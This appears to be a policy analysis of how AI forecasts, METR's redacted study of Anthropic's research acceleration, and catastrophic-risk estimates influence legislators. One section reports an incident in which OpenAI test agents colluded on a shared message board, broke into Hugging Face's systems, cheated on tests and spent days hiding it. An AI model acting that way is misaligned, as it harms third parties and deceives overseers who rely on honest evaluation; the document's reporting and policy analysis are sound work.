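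Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a bigger objection, that the test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs on their own staff's work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap would only delay the forecast, by about a year and a half if horizons double every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that AI's ability to do real work is improving more slowly than the chart implies. This matters to anyone planning around a forecast date.

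### What the chart does not measure

METR uses much of its own page to correct misreadings. Models usually finish two-hour tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and come from a few technical fields. The human times are also closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

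A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50 per cent horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer or attacker who knows which tasks it always completes can rely on it for those.

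In November 2026, METR replaced the exhausted set of tasks with one that has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

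Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this is probably because developers train models by rewarding success, which is easiest where a computer can check the answer. The results matter to legislators who worry that AI will soon run AI research without people, because choosing what to investigate requires judgement.

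### Who in government uses it

METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete has reached officials mostly through other documents and people. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, applied METR's method to its own tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Applying the method would have been much harder if METR had published only the chart.

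In the United States, the chart has been more useful to people asking for new laws than to people writing them. Nguyen and Fithian say it helped prompt the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders to call for slowing AI development. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Sanders then arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September 2026, and Cotra was one of the three speakers.

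None of the laws and bills that set compute thresholds uses a time horizon instead. This is probably wise, because a regulator could hardly enforce a 12-hour limit against a model whose true horizon might be 5 hours or 66. Time horizons are better suited to deciding how urgently to act, because a large error in one model's horizon shifts the forecast date by only a few months.

### AI 2027 and the people who read it

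*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, led the work. In the story, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The project also published its reasoning and a model with code, though most people probably read only the story.

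In an interview published in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the forecast *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. Two months later the administration published an AI action plan whose title began "Winning the Race". After Vance read the forecast, the administration made no decision that the forecasters would have recommended.

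In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the authors' two methods started from METR's time horizons and estimated when they would be long enough for AI to replace the best programmers. The model gave a large probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, the time needed for every later doubling, however many there are, adds up to

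*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = *D* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10*D*.

With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. This date does not depend on the starting horizon, so a model that could do only a few seconds' work today would reach an infinite horizon at the same time as one that could do a day's work. titotal ran the forecast's code with an absurdly short starting horizon and found that the forecast hardly changed. The data that appeared to support the forecast therefore had little effect on it.

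AI 2027 argued for a curve of this kind on the grounds that if AI eventually becomes able to do any task a person can, however long, its horizon will be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point. But this does not show that the speeding up has already begun, or that 10 per cent is the right rate. titotal also complained that the write-up described a calculation the code did not carry out, and that a graph its authors had circulated did not represent their model.

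Eli Lifland, who had led the work on the timeline model, accepted several of these points, corrected the write-up and defended the rest. In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that forecast the full automation of coding about three years later. The group attributed most of the change to lowering its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, an assumption that titotal had also questioned.

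There is little sign that the critique affected how politicians used the forecast. Vance had read the scenario a month before titotal wrote the critique. Criticism from the White House was about the date. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo had said he now expected the key developments around 2030, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained on X that a forecast called "AI 2027" ought to change its name. Making that complaint did not require understanding the model. Publishing the method let a careful reader find real faults, but Krishnan, a political opponent, based his criticism on Kokotajlo's honest revision of the forecast.

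### The forecast that moved twice

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces the five-minute speech, in which Kokotajlo said that AI companies could automate the whole research process "any year now". Kokotajlo put the chance at about 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and called this a personal guess. Kokotajlo did not explain in the speech where the number came from, although the group's model was online for anyone to check.

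Six weeks later the group changed its forecast again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

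The main reason was a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 per cent. They said the model had been wrong and that they did not yet know why. In the meantime they tried several methods.

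| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match the new speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gain in speed per point on an index of benchmarks | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's own figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

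The agreement in the table is less reassuring than it looks, because all the methods rely on recent figures about the same few companies. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. The factor of 1.7 attributes 80 per cent of a doubling to AI, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for an overall speed-up of 1.3, and about 2.4 for a speed-up of 3. Lifland and colleagues treat 1.2 as a plausible figure for May, so at the bottom of METR's range their old model would have been only slightly off.

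An official could therefore check nearly everything about the November forecast except the measurement that moved it, which came from a heavily redacted study.

The group's forecast moved from 2027 to about 2030, then to even odds by the end of 2028, and then back to 2027. The forecasters attribute these changes to new evidence and have published each one. Someone who had drafted a bill around one of those dates might view the changes less favorably. A range covering all these dates would have been more useful. The group's models did produce such ranges, but a scenario with a year in its title draws attention to that year.

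### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the third forecast themselves, after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. It is a regular assessment of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio. About a hundred experts wrote each of the first two full editions, which appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. An advisory panel with members nominated by some thirty countries comments on drafts, but governments do not approve the text line by line as they do with the IPCC's summaries. The report makes no policy recommendations.

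The 2025 edition said that experts disagreed about the pace of progress even over the coming months, with some expecting it to be slow, others rapid and others extremely rapid. The 2026 edition described three possibilities for the period to 2030. Progress might slow or stop, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It might continue at its present rate, or it might accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Neither edition assigned probabilities to these outcomes, and the report has no equivalent of the IPCC's table tying "likely" to a range of probabilities.

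The International AI Safety Report's wording on fast progress is accurate and nearly impossible to attack, but it leaves officials to guess how likely fast progress is, which would help them decide what to do. A government that puts the chance at 2 per cent will act differently from one that puts it at 40 per cent, and both could cite the report. In the Cambridge experiments, vague caveats reduced some readers' trust in a figure, but the report gives no figure at all.

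The report is more precise about the present. The 2026 edition says that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. Cotra, writing a month later, put the best measured model in January at about five hours. Both figures rest on the same sort of test, but the report used a high success rate because it was describing reliable performance, while METR's headline figure uses 50 per cent. A minister who saw only the first figure would get a very different impression of how far AI had come from one who saw only the second.

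*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an introduction for policy readers, calls METR's chart a key reference for the report. *AI 2027* based part of its first model on METR's measurements, and METR's later work on Anthropic changed the November forecast. So the three forecasts are not independent. If METR's tests overstate what AI can do on real work, as Naam argues, then agreement among the three gives an official less confirmation than it seems to.

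The expert report behind California's SB 53 drew on the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* for its categories of risk. The *Singapore Consensus*, an international agreement on priorities for safety research, also built on it. The report thus had a useful influence on documents that shape policy, but this is weaker evidence that its account of future capability changed a decision, because a list of risks and a research agenda would look much the same whether progress was expected to be slow or fast.

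Governments sponsored the International AI Safety Report, but the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. The yearly report also couldn't keep up with the technology. Just after the team finished the first edition, OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model than expected, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note about them. In October 2025, the team began publishing shorter updates between editions.

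| Forecast | Method shown | What it says about the future | Furthest clear use by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Data, code and intervals; some tasks kept private | A doubling time | British agency applied the method to its own tests |
| *AI 2027* and its updates | Model, code and reasoning | A date, revised several times | Vice president read it; author testified to the Senate |
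| International AI Safety Report | Sources and areas of disagreement | Several possibilities without probabilities | Advisers to California drew on its list of risks |

Of the three forecasts, the most open has been used most for technical purposes and the least open has had the most formal standing, but the differences are small. No government appears to have changed a binding decision because of any of them.

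### Have incidents moved lawmakers more?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Chris Painter, METR's president, described the incident at a Senate hearing in September. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

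The timing of Congress's attention to AI fits a response to the incidents of July 2026 much better than a response to the forecasts published in early 2025. In September 2026 Semafor described growing support for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety, while Sanders was preparing another to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the attention to cyberattacks in its title and names Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, as the negotiators of the bipartisan bill.

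The senators on the subcommittee invited Chris Painter, the head of the organisation that produces the best-known chart in AI, but they wanted to hear about a break-in. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) gives the hearing's full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Painter seems to have understood what they wanted. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he told them that policymakers needed reliable information "about what we have actually observed from AI systems".

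Other witnesses also relied on past events. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, called the recent incidents "warning shots". *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites measurements of AI capability. When asked to speed up the code that trains a small model, Anthropic's Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

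A senator can understand an incident without a model, and nobody can dismiss it by questioning an assumption. Critics can challenge every step of a forecast that AI will evade its supervisors, until AI does so. OpenAI acknowledged that the breach was serious, even while calling a lawsuit over it "completely without merit".

Some lawmakers, however, acted before the Hugging Face break-in. California and New York both enacted laws on the most advanced models in 2025. In Congress, Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, had joined Richard Blumenthal a year earlier in proposing that the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Congress had not passed their bill when the break-in happened.

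In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the American government, John Kingdon found that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself and has most effect when it confirms a concern people already have. This seems a better account than crediting either the forecasts or the incident alone. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart was already influencing calls for a slowdown before the idea reached the front pages in the summer of 2026. The forecasts had given some senators and their advisers a way to interpret the incident as an early sign of something larger, not just another hack.

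Kokotajlo told senators that about a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that companies that automated their research would have groups hundreds of times larger. The attack was a vivid illustration of the forecast, which gave senators a reason to worry about more than one company's test.

Incidents and forecasts also lead to different laws. At the hearing, Hawley suggested that a company should pay for the damage its AI causes, which is a remedy for an incident that has already happened. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence responds to a forecast, because nobody has built one yet. Even if incidents decide when Congress acts, forecasts may still affect what its laws cover, though a law written in the weeks after a break-in is likely to deal with break-ins first.

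Neither settled the senators' hardest objection, which was that China might not limit its own AI. Liu reports that the prospect of AI building AI led senators to argue about China rather than about whether 50 per cent was the right figure. Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared that American limits would give China an advantage if it did not adopt its own, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause. Vance had given the same reason sixteen months earlier. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied that a government that restricts its internet so tightly was unlikely to let AI agents operate freely. If Ernst is right, slowing American companies could be a mistake even if AI research is about to become fully automatic, and more detail about time horizons would not change that.

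## What happens when officials get the conclusion but not the evidence?

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Readers of its study, which was behind the AI 2027 group's November forecast, could see the conclusion but little of the evidence. Three weeks after METR published its findings on 5 November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked for the parts that Anthropic had removed.

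### Eleven weeks inside the company

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

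Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The main public evidence for the first claim is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

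| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, barely any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

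Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz adds that they make it hard to maintain that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise carried on at the old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

The causes were harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this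 as very loose evidence.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the researchers could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could tell readers when Anthropic did so and whether a finding depended on the missing information. The researchers found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

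METR published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that, because of these omissions, readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions seem to have hidden more about the cause of the acceleration than about its size. The public index gives 1.9 and METR's judgement from all the evidence was about 2, so the hidden material hardly changed the central figure. But readers have almost no way to check the 80 per cent, because METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version. The cause matters to legislators because a speed-up from hiring would probably level off,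 whereas one from AI could lead to further speed-ups.

Cotra's own use of the headline figure shows what outsiders lose. Progress in capability comes from training computation and from better software. If computation grows no faster than before, software must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate, and Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need computation for experiments, so their labour must speed up by more again:

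labour speed-up = (software speed-up)^(1 ÷ *a*)

Here *a* is the weight of labour in producing better software, compared with computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so *a* is ½ and labour must be 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times faster. If *a* were only ⅓, labour would have to be 2³ to 3³, or 8 to 27, times faster. The details of bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted may well be the best evidence anyone has on *a*. Cotra's calculation is reasonable, but nobody outside Anthropic and the METR team can tell how far to trust it.

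### Two versions of the August report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company said it was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements (Benzinga, 2026).

The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

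The public statement was true of the central estimate and mentioned lower confidence, but readers could not tell from it whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97. Competition doesn't seem to explain the omission, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work and still let these details through in November.

The difference matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Even a seemingly minor objection therefore matters to the decision if it moves the estimate from slightly above twice that rate to slightly below it.

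METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

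METR compared the current pace with Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which it acknowledged may have been unusually slow. The speed-up could be smaller if measured against the company's fastest earlier period, as the policy requires. Reading the hidden evidence might not settle this, since METR had read it and still would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3.

### The committee's letters

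On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee, wrote to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's operations in Britain and Ireland. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply the full report or explain each redaction. Faisal misreads METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a warning about how much further the pace might rise. METR had stated the range clearly in public, so the redactions did not cause the error.

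White replied on the day of the deadline in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious, but refused to provide the full report or the missing information. White gave a single explanation for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

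Byrne (2026) replied within hours in a letter under the same heading. The letter accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Byrne asked for the full report on that basis by 11 December. Neither side had published anything further by 5 December.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. If the danger is that AI is improving too fast, publishing what speeds up research could add to it. Knowing how much each kind of algorithmic improvement had contributed, or that an expected bottleneck had not appeared, would help a rival decide where to spend its computing budget. The company's position is also consistent with chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down.

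But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to go public when METR published. White gave the commercial reason and the safety reason in a single sentence, so outsiders can't tell which reason applies to which redactions. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, also gave both reasons together when he defended the redactions on X.

Byrne's strongest point is that a legislature has to judge risks to the country and can't do so on a company's word. White's letter gives no reason why a confidential copy would be dangerous, though the first request, as Faisal reports it, did not offer confidentiality. Byrne's other remark, that Anthropic's reasoning suggested AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, is less fair, because a company that fears speeding up its rivals has a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial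 one.

Confidential access would add some risk of a leak with each extra reader, and nobody can undo a leak. A committee of MPs with a copy of the report would also probably need outside specialists before it could disagree with METR or have a reason beyond trust to agree. METR's staff had eleven weeks and could question the researchers who produced the data, and they still reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

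### How far the conclusion travelled

People cited the conclusion even though the evidence was missing. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported the doubling for the Associated Press on the day METR published. They said it mattered because most information about AI and its risks had come from the companies themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes forecasters shortening their timelines.

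These readers had reasons to believe METR without seeing its data. METR has evaluated models for years, takes no payment from the companies, and publishes criticism of them. Its finding also agreed with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. Mowshowitz had already expected fast progress and made only minor changes to his views. METR's reputation as an outside reviewer partly took the place of published evidence.

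Officials behaved differently, at least in this one case, since Byrne's first recorded request was for the evidence. This fits the view that officials want to see how a figure was made, but supports it less than it seems to, because Byrne did not say he doubted the estimate and cited Anthropic's agreement with it as a reason to see more. The redactions may also have caused the request, and MPs might not have written to Anthropic if METR had been able to publish everything.

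In September the committee was already planning a hearing on trust and AI security, according to a letter to Byrne from the minister for AI, Narayan (2026). So the assessment gave MPs something specific to pursue but did not start their scrutiny.

The estimate had reached the third stage of uptake by early December, since both sides cited it in official letters, but it had not entered a rule or visibly changed a government decision. We can't tell whether the missing evidence was the obstacle, because the committee had no decision to make that depended on whether the figure was 1.3 or 3. The correspondence also shows little delay, since Anthropic answered in a week and Byrne in a day. Asking for evidence did not prevent anyone in government from acting in the meantime.

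### Ways of showing evidence without publishing it

Officials learn more from a redacted report with a table of what is missing than from a bare number. METR's table shows that the evidence exists and lists the kinds of information a committee should ask for, whereas a "low confidence" label on an intelligence report means that the evidence is thin. The table also improves on METR's earlier practice. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

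Reviewers embedded in a company can test its argument independently, provided they can say what they think. METR could compare the redacted and unredacted drafts it received for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its May 2026 review of the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It objected, for example, that a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

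The reviewers still depend on the company for access. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving its models and making them safe. METR disclosed this and warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure helps readers allow for such pressures, but a legal right of access would reduce them. The outside assessments in the FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this.

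A government body could hold the evidence instead and advise legislators on it. Britain's AI Security Institute has the specialists that a parliamentary committee lacks, and it already tests unreleased models. The government pointed to this work on 3 December when an MP asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). But companies take part voluntarily, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the institute.

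A legislature that does not want to depend on companies' goodwill can try to compel them to share the evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a public report at all, but wants members of Congress to read the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that they subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get the evidence to legislators without publishing it. It might also make companies less willing to invite reviewers in, since Congress could obtain anything METR wrote down.

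Anthropic's unredacted data would be less revealing if it were combined with other companies' data. In a progress report, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer from the inside and combine the results into regular public assessments of the whole industry. An official would then get a figure based on several companies' private data that does not expose any one of them. But there are so few leading developers that a company could use its own numbers to work out a good deal about its rivals from the total.

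## Can estimates of catastrophic AI risk bear the weight of a decision?

Anthropic kept back most of its evidence about the pace of its research, but people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe may have little evidence to show. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should therefore leave such estimates out of policy. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

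### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone betting on a horse is free to accept or ignore a forecast, but a government that uses one to restrict what people may do owes them a reason. The forecaster has to supply that reason.

An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any on record by using a physical theory to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a tested theory of that kind for AI.

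That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these chances of AI causing human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

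The institute published the forecasters' reasons at length. Narayanan and Kapoor read them and found that the forecasters had no quantitative models and mostly speculated about superintelligent AI much as anyone else might. Publishing the reasoning therefore gave critics their best argument. But Narayanan and Kapoor still praise the tournament for its openness. They are much harsher about surveys that report only researchers' average answers, and think policymakers should ignore those surveys.

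Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good record can't stand in for good reasons when the events are rare. Suppose one forecaster always gives an event's true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so overstates any smaller risk. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would get the better Brier score, and they conclude that nobody could detect the second forecaster's fault.

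Their calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1 per cent. About 80,000 questions would then be enough to tell them apart, or about 800 if every question concerned an event that rare. Among 800 such events about 4 should happen, whereas the cautious forecaster's figures imply 8. Testers could therefore detect this overestimation if they asked about enough rare events. The objection still seems right that they wouldn't know whether skill at forecasting, say, bridge collapses carries over to AI.

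The blogger titotal, who found the faults in the AI 2027 model, adds some reasons for the spread in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The most worrying is that estimates depend on the form of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimates were 5 per cent for extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. The institute then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000 although nobody had learned anything new about AI.

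titotal also describes a habit of mistaking a moderate number for a modest one. Somebody who knows nothing about volcanoes may put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years at 5 per cent, to avoid seeming overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Breaking the question into steps can cause the opposite error. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of the Republican nomination, by assuming six stages with a 50 per cent chance of surviving each (0.5⁶ is about 1.6 per cent). But the stages were probably not independent, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was likely to survive the rest.

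### Does doubt about the number favour doing nothing?

Forecasters rightly answer part of this by pointing out that an official who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but one that nobody can check. Numbers make some inconsistencies visible. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-run attack that blacks out the country at 1 per cent. The sceptic can't also say that such an attack would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand, because that would make the overall chance at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's figure.

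Numbers also let readers see how a forecast changes. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. That war had no obvious reference class either, but news about troops arrived every week, and forecasters learned the outcome within months. Events provide much less evidence for updating forecasts of extinction by 2100, which is a reason to prefer forecasts of the earlier steps that would lead to it.

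Besides doubting the numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of that either. Their defence is that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to justify it. This principle assigns the burden of proof but doesn't show that the risk is low. Someone who thinks that governments owe people protection as well as liberty could put the burden on AI companies instead.

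They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This means judging every policy by the lowest estimate, which isn't neutral. It rules out any precaution that has drawbacks and helps only if the risk is real, even if most experts think it is.

Another commenter pointed out that a single probability of doom doesn't show how much a policy would change the risk. For example, the chance that an asteroid destroys us depends on whether we assume somebody will try to deflect it. An official considering a policy needs estimates of the risk with it and without it.

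Some of these objections apply whatever method is used. Nobody can check a probability of extinction against outcomes, and if the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability appears to justify anything. But the unexplained spread in the estimates, their sensitivity to wording, and their lack of information about policy come largely from asking people for one overall figure without making them work it out. A better method could reduce those problems.

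### From an attack to a yearly loss

The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a non-profit research group. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The team began by choosing scenarios, each made up of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of these give 560 combinations. Four cybersecurity experts helped the team discard the implausible and uncommon ones, which left nine. These range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state that sabotages a power grid.

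For each scenario, the team estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, to divide an attempt into stages, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. They estimate the probability of completing each stage given that the attacker has completed the previous one, so they can multiply the probabilities without treating the stages as independent.

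The team first fills in these figures for attackers who don't use AI, using incident reports and past cases, and a specialist reviews each set. To see whether reviewers paid attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three.

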